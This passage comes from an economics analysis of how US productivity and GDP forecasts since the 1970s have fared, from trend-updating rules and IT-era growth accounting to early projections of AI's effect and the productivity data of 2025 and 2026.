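Better statistics would not have removed the delay. Productivity growth swings so much from year to year that a real change in the trend takes years to stand out. Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule reproduces the forecasts closely:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest year's growth − old estimate)

The difference in brackets is the surprise. The forecaster treats 11.5 percent of it as information about the trend and the rest as noise.

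The rule comes from the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a slowly changing quantity through noisy measurements. The underlying model assumes that growth in any year equals the trend plus noise, and that the trend itself drifts by a small random amount each year. The weight λ then depends only on r, the variance of the drift divided by the variance of the noise:

λ² = r × (1 − λ)

A weight of 0.115 corresponds to an r of 0.015, which means the trend typically moves about an eighth as much in a year as the noise does. The value comes from James Stock and Mark Watson's estimate using quarterly GDP data. It is very uncertain, and some estimates of this kind are consistent with a weight of zero.

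Suppose a forecaster estimates the trend at 1.5 percent, and growth then rises to 2.5 percent and stays there. After one year the surprise is a full point, so the estimate rises to 1.615 percent. The next surprise is only 0.885 points, and the estimate rises to 1.717. The remaining gap shrinks by 11.5 percent a year, so the share of the change that the forecaster has taken in after n years is

1 − 0.885ⁿ

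The rule's estimate reflects 46 percent of a change in trend growth after five years and about 70 percent after ten. It would reach 1.96 percent in year five and 2.2 percent in year ten, even though growth had been 2.5 percent throughout. If agents had raised trend growth by one point from the start of 2026, the estimate would reflect only 0.12 points of that increase by early 2027 and less than half of it by early 2031.

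A larger weight on new data speeds up learning but also makes the estimate noisier. With a weight of 0.219, which one study estimated, a forecaster takes in 71 percent of a lasting change in five years. Applied to the data of the time, that weight would have given a trend of 0.8 percent in January 1997 and 3.2 percent in January 2004. Both figures are further from the growth that followed than the 1.0 and 2.6 percent that the 0.115 rule gave.

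Edge and colleagues ran the 0.115 rule twice, once on the figures available each January and once on the revised figures of February 2004.

| | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, data available at the time | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Rule, revised data | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The real-time version dips in 1997 and 2002 and rises again afterwards, as the survey does. The comparison also separates the two causes of the delay. Accurate data would have given forecasters a better starting point, with a January 1997 estimate 0.7 points higher, but would not have made them much quicker to raise their estimates. The estimate would still have risen by only 0.1 points over the next two years and reached 2.0 percent in 2001, when the boom was about to give way to recession.

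Roughly two thirds of the 2000 jump in the real-time estimate came from revisions to the figures for earlier years. The estimate rose by 0.5 points, but a year of growth at 2.8 percent would have lifted an estimate of 1.4 percent by only 0.16 points.

The rule describes the forecasts but not how economists arrived at them. According to Krane, forecasters changed their minds when several kinds of evidence agreed. Fast growth had come with low unemployment and low inflation, which suggested that the economy was not overheating. Forecasters had also underestimated every major part of private domestic spending, so the strength was not confined to one industry. Waiting for such evidence is sensible, and it produces about the same delay as the rule.

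### Too high by 2004

Forecasters fully accepted the boom only when it was nearly over. According to the figures available in January 2004, productivity grew by 4.8 percent in 2002 and 4.2 percent in 2003. The survey's median forecast rose to 2.5 percent that year, but Kishor calculates that growth over the next decade averaged 1.3 percent a year.

The later forecast was too high by 1.2 points a year. The median forecast of 1.5 percent in the 1990s had been too low by 0.6 to 1.2 points, since growth over the following decade was 2.1 to 2.7 percent, depending on the starting year. The second miss was therefore at least as large as the first, though it gets much less attention. After ten years, growth 1.2 points slower than forecast leaves productivity 11 percent below the forecast level.

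CBO was more sceptical than the survey panel. Jorgenson and colleagues report that CBO interpreted the surge after 2000 largely as a one-time rise in the level of productivity, which would not continue as faster growth. It held its forecast at 2.2 percent from 2002 to 2004 while the panel's went up. CBO was right to distinguish a higher level from faster growth, but 2.2 percent was still far too high, and it raised its forecast to 2.4 percent in 2005. In January 2007 it was still forecasting 2.3 percent.

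In hindsight, CBO dates the slowdown to 2006 and says that economists don't fully understand its causes. The severe recession of 2007 to 2009 and the weak recovery explain some of it, and slower growth of the labor force held back investment. Forecasters could not have predicted these developments from the productivity figures of 2004.

### The slowdown of the 1970s

The Council of Economic Advisers is the only body with a fairly consistent record from the 1970s, and it took five years to recognise the full size of the slowdown. It estimated trend growth for the whole economy at 2.8 percent in 1970, then lowered the estimate to 2.4 percent in 1974, 2.1 percent in 1977 and 1.5 percent in 1979. Some economists took longer to accept even part of the slowdown. Edge and colleagues mention that George Perry was still very optimistic about the trend in 1977.

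A deep recession made the change harder to see. Productivity usually falls in a recession and rebounds in the recovery, so a few bad years in the mid-1970s could have been either a temporary dip or the start of a lasting slowdown. The updating rule doesn't distinguish between the two. It would have cut the estimate from 2.7 percent in 1974 to 1.7 percent in 1976, then raised it to 2.0 percent in 1977. The council changed its estimate less often and reached about the same figure in 1977.

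The council's record in the 1980s was worse. After lowering its forecast to 1.5 percent, it raised it to 2.1 percent in 1983 and kept it between 1.8 and 2.1 percent until 1991. Over those years the rule gave estimates of 1.0 to 1.6 percent. Part of the gap in 1983 is justified, since a projection that begins in a slump should include some rebound, but that can't explain a forecast of 1.9 percent in 1989, late in a long expansion. The council didn't return to 1.4 percent until 1992, a few years before productivity sped up.

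### From productivity to GDP

An error in the productivity trend carries over into the GDP forecast, because long-run GDP growth is roughly productivity growth plus growth in hours worked. CBO (2002), an earlier edition of the agency's review, lists forecasts of average GDP growth over five years. The table shows some of the errors in percentage points a year, with a plus sign where the forecast was too high. The Blue Chip consensus is an average of about 50 private forecasts.

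| Period | Actual growth, percent | CBO | White House | Blue Chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–82 | 1.8 | +3.0 | +3.0 | no forecast |
| 1986–90 | 3.2 | +0.1 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| 1991–95 | 2.3 | 0.0 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| 1996–2000 | 4.0 | −2.0 | −1.7 | −2.0 |
| 1997–2001 | 3.4 | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.0 |

Forecast errors were small when the trend was steady, but when it had shifted, all the forecasters missed in the same direction by similar amounts. CBO's growth forecast for 1996 to 2000 was too low by 2 percentage points a year, so GDP in 2000 was about 10 percent higher than it had expected.

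No forecaster in the table did much better than CBO. The White House was the most accurate for 1996 to 2000, but its forecasts are usually higher than the others, partly because it assumes that Congress will adopt the president's policies. Its five-year forecasts made from 1979 to 2018 were too high by 0.5 points on average, compared with 0.2 points for CBO's. The average error, ignoring direction, was 1.0 point for the White House and 0.8 points for both CBO and the Blue Chip consensus. The Blue Chip average of 50 private forecasts was no more accurate than CBO alone because all the forecasters relied on the same official statistics.

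Productivity explains only part of these errors. In the late 1970s, CBO presented its longer projections as goals for the economy, and two recessions followed. For 1996 to 2000, CBO had forecast productivity growth of 1.2 percent, but it was actually 2.5 percent by Krane's figures. Scaled by the nonfarm business sector's share of GDP, that 1.3-point miss accounts for roughly 1 point of the 2-point error. Most of the rest came from people working more hours than CBO had expected.

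The extra hours may have resulted from slow learning. Edge and colleagues simulated a lasting one-point rise in productivity growth in a standard model of the economy. If households and firms recognise the rise at once, long-term interest rates go up, firms have more capital than they want, and investment and hours fall sharply. If people learn at the speed of the 0.115 rule, they think the extra output is temporary. Interest rates hardly move at first, and investment and hours rise together for years, as they did in the late 1990s. The result depends on ordinary firms learning no faster than professional forecasters. If they don't, a forecaster who misses a shift in productivity will tend to underestimate employment as well.

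The change in definitions also makes these errors look larger. CBO compares its old forecasts with the latest data, which count software as investment, but forecasters in 1996 were not using that definition of GDP. The change accounts for perhaps 0.2 to 0.4 points of the 2-point miss.

Even so, the run of misses was extraordinary by past standards. Krane examined the forecasts that five groups made early each year from 1996 to 1999 for growth in that year. All five were too low in all four years, by 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points on average. An error that large in a given direction should happen about once in six years, so if errors are independent, four in a row should happen in about one of every 1,300 four-year periods. From 1980 to 1995, none of the five had been wrong in the same direction four years in a row, by any amount.

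The four consecutive errors had a common cause. Krane finds that forecasters followed their usual procedure of treating each surprise as temporary, updating the next few months, and letting the rest of the forecast return to their assumption about long-run growth. Between 1996 and early 1999, that assumption stayed between 2 and 2.5 percent. As long as it was too low, each year's forecast would be too low as well. Forecasters raised the assumption to about 3 percent around the start of 2000, shortly before the economy weakened.

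### Was 1.5 percent a bad forecast?

Kishor rightly calls the survey's 1.5 percent forecast optimistic relative to the figures available in February 1997. Productivity growth had averaged 0.7 percent over the previous ten years and 1.0 percent over the previous five, and the updating rule gave 1.0 percent. Blinder's 1.1 percent matched the average since the early 1970s.

An economist would have had to disbelieve the official statistics to forecast productivity growth of 2.5 percent, and there was some reason to. In 1996 Carol Corrado and Larry Slifman showed that measured productivity growth was slowest among unincorporated businesses, where output is hardest to measure, which raised the possibility that the statistics were seriously distorted. The same year Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, suggested that computers and telecommunications would raise productivity appreciably,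 perhaps within a few years. He turned out to be right, but he gave no figure that forecasters could have used in a budget projection.

The forecasts of early 1999 are harder to excuse. By then the published figures showed growth of 2.5, 1.4 and 2.1 percent in the previous three years, an average of 2.0. The council still forecast 1.3 percent, and the survey median was only slightly above its old 1.5. CBO had moved to 1.8 percent using the same data, so a better forecast was possible.

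What the published forecasts most lacked was a range. The model behind the updating rule can supply one. Over ten years, a trend forecast can go wrong because the estimate of today's trend is off, because the trend drifts, and because ordinary noise doesn't average out completely. Edge and colleagues note that the typical yearly swing in productivity growth is about as large as the historical shifts in the trend, or roughly 1.4 points. With a weight of 0.115, the standard deviations of the three errors are then:

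- 0.47 points for today's trend (1.4 × √0.115)
- 0.34 points for drift over the decade
- 0.44 points for noise (1.4 / √10)

The errors are independent in the model, so their variances add, and the combined standard deviation is 0.73 points. The 90 percent range is about 1.2 points either way, so the 1990s forecast of 1.5 percent should have come with a range of 0.3 to 2.7 percent, and the 2004 forecast of 2.5 percent with a range of 1.3 to 3.7 percent.

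The highest outcome for the 1990s forecasts, 2.7 percent, and the outcome after 2004, 1.3 percent, are both at the edge of these ranges. Two results like this within about a decade suggest that the true range is even wider, as expected, since the calculation leaves out data revisions. CBO's own figures also imply a wide range. In February 2023 it projected GDP growth of 1.9 percent a year for five years. Based on its past errors, it gave a two-thirds chance that the outcome would be between 0.6 and 3.1 percent.

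In the six projections that use the task formula, AI adds between 0.07 and 1.0 points a year to TFP growth, and most of the estimates are below 0.7. The uncertainty about growth without AI, 1.2 points either way, is larger than any of these estimates. Even if AI adds half a point a year for a decade, productivity growth could easily be below a trend forecast made today. Growth half a point above that forecast would not be unusual even without AI.

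## How technology-based projections fared

While trend forecasters waited for the statistics to change, other economists projected productivity from the technology. They based their estimates on how much firms spent on computers, how fast chip prices fell and how long a factory takes to reorganize. Most projections for AI agents use the same approach.

### Waiting for the computer

According to Reed College's teaching note *Case of the Day*, the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* of 12 July 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Firms had spent billions on computers, yet output per hour had grown by only about 1.4 percent a year since the early 1970s. Solow's remark left economists asking whether the productivity gains were late or would never come, though he made no forecast himself.

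In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David argued that the productivity gains from computers were late. He compared computers with electric motors, which, as Sytsma recounts, took 30 to 40 years to speed up American productivity growth. The first factory owners to adopt motors put one in place of the steam engine and changed nothing else. A steam engine drove every machine through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts ran. The large gains came when owners gave machines their own motors, arranged the machines in the order of the work and built assembly lines.

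David's argument implies that productivity gains will come, but their timing depends on when the count starts. Counting 30 to 40 years from the first business computers of the 1950s puts the gains between the 1980s and the late 1990s, while counting from the personal computers of the early 1980s puts them in the 2010s or early 2020s. Productivity growth rose after 1995, and Sytsma reports that most economists now attribute the surge to information technology (IT) reaching maturity.

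Growth in the stock of computers better explains the first years of the boom. Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, had concluded that people expected too much of computers, because they were still a small part of the economy's capital. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, estimated that the hardware stock grew 17.5 percent a year from 1991 to 1995 and that its income share was 1.4 percent. Multiplying the two gives a contribution to growth of about a quarter of a point a year. For 1996 to 1999 the figures were 36 percent and 1.8 percent, or about 0.6 points. Firms could produce that increase by buying more computers, without reorganizing.

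David's explanation fits the years after 2001 better. Arnold (2007) found in the CBO study *Labor Productivity* that firms cut their investment after the technology crash, so capital deepening added 0.6 percentage points a year less to productivity growth in 2002 to 2005 than in 1996 to 2001. Productivity growth still rose from 2.5 to 3.2 percent a year because TFP growth doubled, as one would expect if firms had spent the 1990s buying machines and the next few years learning to use them. But the surge was short, and productivity grew by only 1.6 percent a year from the end of 2003 to the end of 2006. Arnold also notes that European firms could buy the same equipment but had no such surge, and that economists hadn't agreed on why.

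In 1999, Michael Kiley, a Federal Reserve economist, measured how the delay affected growth. Kiley assumed that installing computers disrupts a firm's normal work, and estimated that computers had lowered output growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year since the mid-1970s but would add about half a point once the investment boom ended. Productivity growth did rise when investment fell, but Oliner and Sichel doubted Kiley's explanation because computers keep needing support and training long after firms install them.

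### Making computers, using computers and everything else

In a 2000 paper, Oliner and Sichel used growth accounting to explain why productivity growth rose by 1.05 percentage points between the first and second halves of the 1990s. They attributed 0.46 points to firms' growing use of IT and 0.26 points to more efficient production of computers, including the chips inside them. Together these made up about two thirds of the rise. Oliner and Sichel suspected that a sizable part of the boost would last for several years but gave no figure. Robert Gordon was more skeptical. He attributed half a point of the growth in 1995 to 1999 to the business cycle and found almost no improvement in total factor productivity outside the computer industry.

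Oliner and Sichel (2002), in *Information Technology and Productivity*, turned the decomposition into a projection. They measured the use of IT as before and inferred efficiency gains in making it from falling prices. Chip prices were falling about 45 percent a year relative to those of other goods, which chipmakers could not have sustained without becoming much more efficient. A study of Intel's processors found that shrinking profit margins explained only a small part of the fall.

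They then asked how fast the economy would grow if each part settled at a steady rate. For the low case, they assumed that chip prices would fall 31 percent a year, the long-run average, and that IT industries would stop growing as a share of the economy. For the high case, they assumed that chip prices would fall 38 percent a year and that the IT share would grow. The table shows the contributions in percentage points a year.

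| Source of productivity growth | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 | Projection, low | Projection, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of IT | 0.46 | 1.02 | 0.88 | 1.31 |
| Making of IT | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Everything else | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Labor productivity growth, percent a year | 1.54 | 2.43 | 1.98 | 2.84 |

Oliner and Sichel called their results "structured guesses" for roughly the next decade. They projected productivity growth of more than 3 percent if chip prices kept falling at the pace of the late 1990s, and as little as 1.5 percent if the IT industries shrank to their early-1990s size, but they thought both cases less likely.

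Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh (2002), in *Projecting Productivity Growth*, built a similar model the same summer. They assumed that output and the capital stock would grow at the same rate, which leads to

productivity growth = (capital quality + labor quality + TFP in IT + other TFP − drag from fixed land) / 0.656

Capital quality rises when firms shift their investment toward equipment that earns more per dollar each year, mostly computers. The drag arises because land doesn't grow with the workforce. Dividing by 0.656 allows for the extra capital that firms install when TFP rises, so each point of TFP growth adds 1.5 points to productivity growth. Their central case was

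(0.75 + 0.15 + 0.44 + 0.20 − 0.09) / 0.656 = 2.21 percent a year

Jorgenson and colleagues' low and high cases were 1.33 and 2.92 percent. They based their three cases on the pace of chip development. Chipmakers had shortened the time between generations from three years to two around 1995, and an industry forecast projected a return to three years after 2003. The high case kept the two-year cycle, the low case returned to three years immediately, and the central case averaged the two.

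Faster progress in making IT accounts for only 0.23 points of the 1.59-point gap between the low and high cases. The assumption about other TFP accounts for 0.32 points, and capital quality for the remaining 1.05. Faster chip development encourages firms to buy computers, but Jorgenson and colleagues took all three inputs from past averages. The result therefore depended mainly on whether investment would look like the boom of 1995 to 2000 or the two decades before it.

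### Before and after 2005

The 2002 projections were close to actual growth over ten years because two large errors in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. Productivity grew by 3.2 percent a year from 2002 to 2005, above the top of both ranges. CBO's later review puts growth from 2006 to 2022 at 1.4 percent a year, near the bottom of Jorgenson and colleagues' range and well below Oliner and Sichel's. If growth from 2006 to 2011 matched that average, growth over the ten years from 2002 was about 2.1 percent a year. A five-year budget based on either projection would have misjudged productivity growth by about a percentage point a year in one direction or the other.

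Bradford DeLong and Lawrence Summers told a Federal Reserve conference in 2001 that productivity might grow at least as fast as in the late 1990s, and *The Economist* attributed a figure of 3.0 percent to Summers. For four years that looked like the most accurate forecast.

Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh raised their central projection of annual productivity growth to 2.56 percent in *Will the U.S. Productivity Resurgence Continue?* (December 2004), with a range of 1.35 to 3.22 percent. Growth over the following decade was about 1.3 percent a year, slightly below the bottom of that range. The miss was larger on the official measure, because their broader definition of the economy gives growth rates about 0.15 points lower than the official one.

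Jorgenson and colleagues raised their assumption for TFP outside IT from 0.20 to 0.45 points a year. In their equation, that change adds 0.38 points to projected productivity growth. The whole forecast rose by 0.35, so the other changes roughly cancelled out. The 0.45 was the average for 1990 to 2003, which now included the surge after 2001. They warned that part of that surge was probably temporary, but projected the average forward anyway. The new assumption was not based on an argument about technology, and it failed in the same way as the survey of professional forecasters, whose median that year was 2.5 percent.

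The next update, *Potential Growth of the U.S. Economy* (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2006), did no better. It projected GDP growth of about 3 percent a year, with a pessimistic case of 1.9 percent. Actual growth over the next ten years, which included the deepest recession since the 1930s, was about 1.5 percent. In a later industry breakdown published by the Cato Institute, Jorgenson, Ho and Jon Samuels dated the end of the resurgence to the mid-2000s.

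Oliner and Sichel's assumption that IT would at least hold its share of the economy also now looks doubtful. They expected hardware and software to earn between 5.1 and 5.9 percent of business income, up from 4.4 percent. Jones and Tonetti found that computers' share has fallen to about 3 percent, although they may define the category differently.

### Adding up savings by industry

Other forecasters based their projections on how much firms could save. In 2001 Robert Litan and Alice Rivlin of the Brookings Institution asked experts to study the firms that used the internet most intensively in each of eight industries, from trucking to health care. According to Litan, these industries made up over 70 percent of GDP. The experts estimated how much the rest of each industry would save over five years by copying those firms. Litan and Rivlin called the results educated guesses. In a chapter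 available online (Brookings 2016), they concluded that the internet would probably add 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

The news site CIOL reported their total savings as $125 billion to $251 billion, or 1.25 to 2.5 percent of a $10 trillion GDP. Spread over five years, that gives their range for growth of 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points a year. Unlike many enthusiasts of the time, they expected the gains to come from existing companies rather than new internet firms.

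Measured productivity is consistent with their estimate but can't confirm it. By Arnold's figures, growth averaged 2.5 percent a year from late 1995 to early 2001 and 2.8 percent from then to the end of 2006, an increase of 0.3 points, which is within their range. But the internet was already spreading in the earlier period, and the later one began with a recession and ended in a slowdown. Growth then fell by half while people used the internet more than ever, so something else must have affected productivity growth more than the internet did.

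Martin Brookes and Zaki Wahhaj of Goldman Sachs were more optimistic a year earlier. In *The Shocking Economic Effect of B2B* (2000), they forecast that online trade between businesses would add about 0.25 percentage points a year to growth in the large rich economies for ten years and eventually raise output by about 5 percent. They estimated how much each industry would save on its purchases, then traced the savings through the economy using input-output tables, which record how much industries buy from one another.

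Oliner and Sichel made a rough check at the time. They took a generous estimate of all online sales in 1999, $135 billion, and assumed that selling online cut costs by 10 percent, since books and CDs were 9 to 16 percent cheaper on the internet. That gave savings of $15 billion, or 0.2 percent of business output, which works out to well under 0.1 points a year over four years. Nobody has isolated the effect over the following decade. An extra quarter point a year would be hard to detect in a period when growth first rose by 0.7 points and then fell by 1.8.

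Skeptics of the period also reasoned from the technology. *No Productivity Boom for Workers*, a late-1990s essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, pointed out that 71 percent of white-collar workers in services were managers, professionals and sales staff, whose work is much harder to speed up than back-office processing. Acemoglu makes a similar argument about AI and tasks that depend on context. The 1990s argument was wrong for about a decade. Arnold cites research showing that productivity growth in services had increased by more than the early data suggested.

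### The first AI projections

Consulting firms published the first prominent forecasts of AI's effect on growth between 2016 and 2018. Accenture's *Why Artificial Intelligence Is the Future of Growth* (2016) treated AI as a new factor of production alongside labor and capital, and on that basis projected that by 2035 AI could raise US growth from 2.6 to 4.6 percent a year and roughly double growth across 12 rich economies. PwC's *Sizing the Prize* (2017) projected that AI could raise global GDP in 2030 by up to 14 percent, or $15.7 trillion. More than half of the gain would come from consumers buying better and more personalized products, and the rest from productivity.

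McKinsey's *Notes from the AI Frontier* (2018) used a simulation in which firms adopt five kinds of AI along an S-curve. McKinsey projected that about 70 percent of companies would use at least one kind by 2030, and that AI would add around 1.2 percentage points a year to global GDP growth, or about 16 percent to global GDP by then.

None of these dates has arrived, so no one can judge the forecasts yet. Early evidence for the two that end in 2030 is weak. Fortune (2025) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI had added about 0.7 percent to US GDP since 2022, of which official statistics recorded only 0.2 percent. Most of that was spending on AI equipment rather than productivity gains among AI users. In March 2026, the bank still found no widespread productivity gains among users, according to Fortune (2026).

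To match PwC's global figure, starting from 0.7 percent in mid-2025, the United States would need AI to add about 2.3 percentage points a year to growth until the end of 2030. To match McKinsey's, it would need about 2.6. Both rates are higher than in Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario, which averages about 2 points a year, but much lower than in their extreme scenario.

McKinsey's adoption forecast did better. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 69 percent of firms used AI, which already matches the forecast, although the Census Bureau's figure is much lower. Firms may have adopted AI on schedule but used it too lightly to produce the projected gains.

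Even if the consultants' projections come true, it would also be hard to give them credit. They wrote before anyone had released a capable language model, and the AI they had in mind recognized images, made predictions from data and followed scripts. If agents raise GDP by 14 percent by 2030, PwC's number will be correct, but the gain will have come from a kind of AI it did not have in mind. Accenture's 4.6 percent for 2035 now falls within the 4 to 5 percent that Moll and Imas consider reasonable, but their range is for a technology that did not exist in 2016.

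### Technologists or trend followers?

David was right in 1990 to expect productivity growth to pick up, while official forecasters still expected growth of 1.2 or 1.3 percent in 1997. This was the technologists' clearest success, though David did not predict the size or date of the pickup. By 2002 technologists and official forecasters were projecting almost the same growth, and in 2004 they made the same mistake. From 2016 to 2022, extrapolating the trend was more accurate than the consultants' projections, because productivity grew at about its usual slow pace.

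Overall, the record favors neither group. Reasoning from the technology has helped predict the direction of change, but the resulting numerical forecasts have been no more reliable than extrapolating a trend, mainly because forecasters took the most important inputs from recent data.

Even this comparison makes technology-based forecasts look more accurate than they were, because people remember forecasts selectively. David's paper became famous partly because productivity took off five years later. Forecasts of a boom from a technology that disappointed are much harder to find. The choice of technologies has the same bias. Aghion and Bunel, for example, base one of their AI estimates on electricity and computers, two of the most successful inventions in history. That method assumes that AI is comparable to them, which is part of what the forecast is supposed to establish.

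Projections collected before the outcome was known make a fairer sample. In 2002 Oliner and Sichel collected eleven projections of US productivity growth, including their own. Ten gave figures. With Jorgenson and colleagues' projection adjusted to the official measure, the ten midpoints range from 2.0 to 2.9 percent, and their median of 2.3 is close to the roughly 2.1 percent that followed. But none of the eleven projected that growth would exceed 3 percent for four years and then slow to less than half that rate. Kiley was the most optimistic, at 2.6 to 3.2 percent. The Council of Economic Advisers' projection of 2.1 percent and CBO's of 2.2 were as accurate as any based on a model of the chip industry.

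The table lists the forecasts in order of publication. Growth rates are for US labor productivity unless it says otherwise.

| Forecast | Method | Number | Outcome | Reason for the hit or miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David, 1990, in Sytsma | Comparison with factory electrification | Gains will come late; no size or date | Growth rose after 1995 | Right direction; cheaper chips and heavy investment explain much of the timing |
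| Oliner and Sichel, 2000 | Growth accounting | A sizable part of the pickup will last several years | 2.8 percent a year, 2001–06 | Right until about 2005, as TFP took over from investment |
| Brookes and Wahhaj, 2000 | Savings on purchases, traced through suppliers | 0.25 points a year on GDP growth for ten years | Nobody has isolated it | Effect too small to separate from other swings |
| Litan and Rivlin, 2001, for Brookings | Experts' savings estimates for eight industries | 0.25 to 0.5 points a year for five years | Growth up by 0.3 points | Consistent, but other causes could explain it |
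| Oliner and Sichel, 2002 | Growth accounting with steady-state assumptions | 2.0 to 2.8 percent a year for about ten years | About 2.1 percent | Too low before 2005 and too high after |
| Jorgenson and colleagues, 2002 | Same, with three chip scenarios | 2.2 percent a year (1.3 to 2.9) for ten years | About 2.1 percent | Same offsetting errors |
| Jorgenson and colleagues, 2004 | Same, with newer data | 2.6 percent a year (1.4 to 3.2) for ten years | About 1.3 percent | Projected a temporary TFP surge forward |
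| Jorgenson and colleagues, 2006 | Same | GDP growth of 3.0 percent a year (1.9 to 3.5) | About 1.5 percent | Slower productivity growth and a deep recession |
| Accenture, 2016 | AI as a new factor of production | US growth of 4.6 percent a year by 2035 | Not yet due | Too early to judge |
| PwC, 2017 | Model of the world economy | World GDP up to 14 percent higher in 2030 | Far behind so far | Few measured gains among AI's users |
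| McKinsey, 2018 | Simulated adoption of five kinds of AI | World GDP about 16 percent higher by 2030 | Adoption may be on track, gains far behind | Firms use AI lightly |

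## Checking projections against the first data

In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published its first official figure for US labor productivity growth in 2025, 2.2 percent, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It lowered the figure to 2.1 percent later that month, according to *Productivity Increased in Q4* (2026), a summary of the release in the trade paper Used Car News. Press reports often give 2.7 percent instead, which Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in February, before the official figure existed. The first official figure for 2024 was also 2.7 percent, as Marketplace (2025) reported.

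The table shows percentage growth in output per hour in the nonfarm business sector, as the bureau first published it and after a later revision.

| Period | First figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, annual average | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 2025, annual average | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 to fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
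| Third quarter of 2026 alone, at an annual rate | 3.6 | 4.9 |

Productivity grew more slowly in 2025 than in 2024, although many more firms were using AI. Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.3 percent a year, according to the December edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is faster than the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle and about the same as the average of 2.2 percent since 1947.

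The 4.9 percent rate for the third quarter of 2026 is the highest quarterly rate since 2020, but a single quarter means little. In March the bureau put the third quarter of 2025 at 5.2 percent, so it must have since revised that figure to below 4.9. Two quarters after that apparent surge, growth in the business sector was close to zero.

Revisions to hours matter as much as revisions to output. In March the bureau lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 through the third quarter of 2025 and did not change its output estimates. This raised measured productivity growth for 2024 by 0.2 percentage points, about three times the yearly effect that Acemoglu projects for AI.

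### An early sign of AI or an older trend

Brynjolfsson inferred that productivity was rising because output seemed to be growing much faster than employment. The government had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while GDP seemed to be growing at 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter, according to Fortune (2026). He estimated that productivity was growing at nearly double the past decade's average of 1.4 percent a year, and concluded that the United States was leaving the investment phase of AI and entering a "harvest phase".

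The GDP figure was an estimate from partial data. The first official figure for the quarter was lower, at 1.4 percent, partly because of a government shutdown, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (2026). The comparison also depends on the baseline. The Canadian bank BMO's *Is the U.S. Productivity Revival Sustainable?* (2026) puts average productivity growth over the past ten years at 2.0 percent, and against that average 2025 was an ordinary year. Brynjolfsson's number looks more accurate as a measure of growth from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, for which the revised official figure is 2.5 percent.

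Output can also grow faster than employment without any new technology. The Economist calculates that output has outgrown employment by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of the years since 1950. It also points to tighter immigration policy, which removes workers from construction and other industries with relatively low output per worker. This raises average output per worker even if nobody produces more. BMO adds that Americans have filed 450,200 business applications a month since 2020, compared with 237,500 from 2009 to 2019, and that new firms often adopt the latest technology.

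Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board think the pickup mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI. The strongest evidence for their view comes from splitting productivity growth into its parts, as Li (2026) does for the business sector in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*. Li separates out utilization, which is how intensively firms use their workers and machines.

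| Percent a year | 1996–2004 | 2005–2022 | Early 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| TFP, adjusted for utilization | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Growth in output per hour rose by one percentage point after 2022. Investment and utilization account for roughly 0.6 points of the increase, total factor productivity (TFP) for only 0.2, and a more skilled or experienced workforce for the rest. TFP grew almost three times as fast during the computer boom as it has since 2023.

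The latest readings are weaker still. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), TFP grew by 1.1 percent in the year to mid-2026, but fell by 0.4 percent when adjusted for utilization. Firms got more out of the same people and equipment by working them harder, which they can't do indefinitely.

The two sides disagree more about AI's current effect on productivity than about its eventual effect. Carollo and colleagues think AI will probably have large and lasting effects. Daniel Rock, who developed the productivity J-curve with Brynjolfsson and Syverson, takes a position between them in the newsletter geekway's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. He thinks the AI effects now showing up in the statistics come from the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is too new to have had much effect.

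Brynjolfsson has a $400 bet with Robert Gordon that productivity growth will average more than 1.8 percent a year over the 2020s. Growth has averaged 2.3 percent for nearly seven years, so he wins if it averages about 0.8 percent for the rest of the decade. The bet doesn't depend on what causes the growth, so he could win even if AI contributed nothing.

### Are AI's heaviest users growing faster?

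If AI is already raising productivity, productivity growth should have picked up most in the industries that use it most. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that a few industries account for most of the pickup since late 2022. Industries with more AI use grew faster, but AI use explained little of the overall change. Syverson (2026) also found a positive link between an industry's AI adoption in 2025 and its contribution to the pickup, but the link was too weak to rule out chance.

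Li looked at the four sectors with the highest adoption. Professional services contributed more to productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 than before the pandemic, but information, finance and education did not.

Output per worker in the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data processing, rose by 13.7 percent in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.2 percent in the whole economy. These figures come from the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The sector's average since 2010 is 7.7 percent, so it grew about six points faster than usual. It produces roughly 5 percent of GDP, so the extra growth would add about 0.3 points to productivity growth in the whole economy, a large effect for a sector with 1.8 percent of the workers.

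Some of it probably comes from selling AI rather than using it. A company that rents out computing power can produce much more with few extra staff, and statisticians count that output in the same sector as the work of programmers who use AI to write code.

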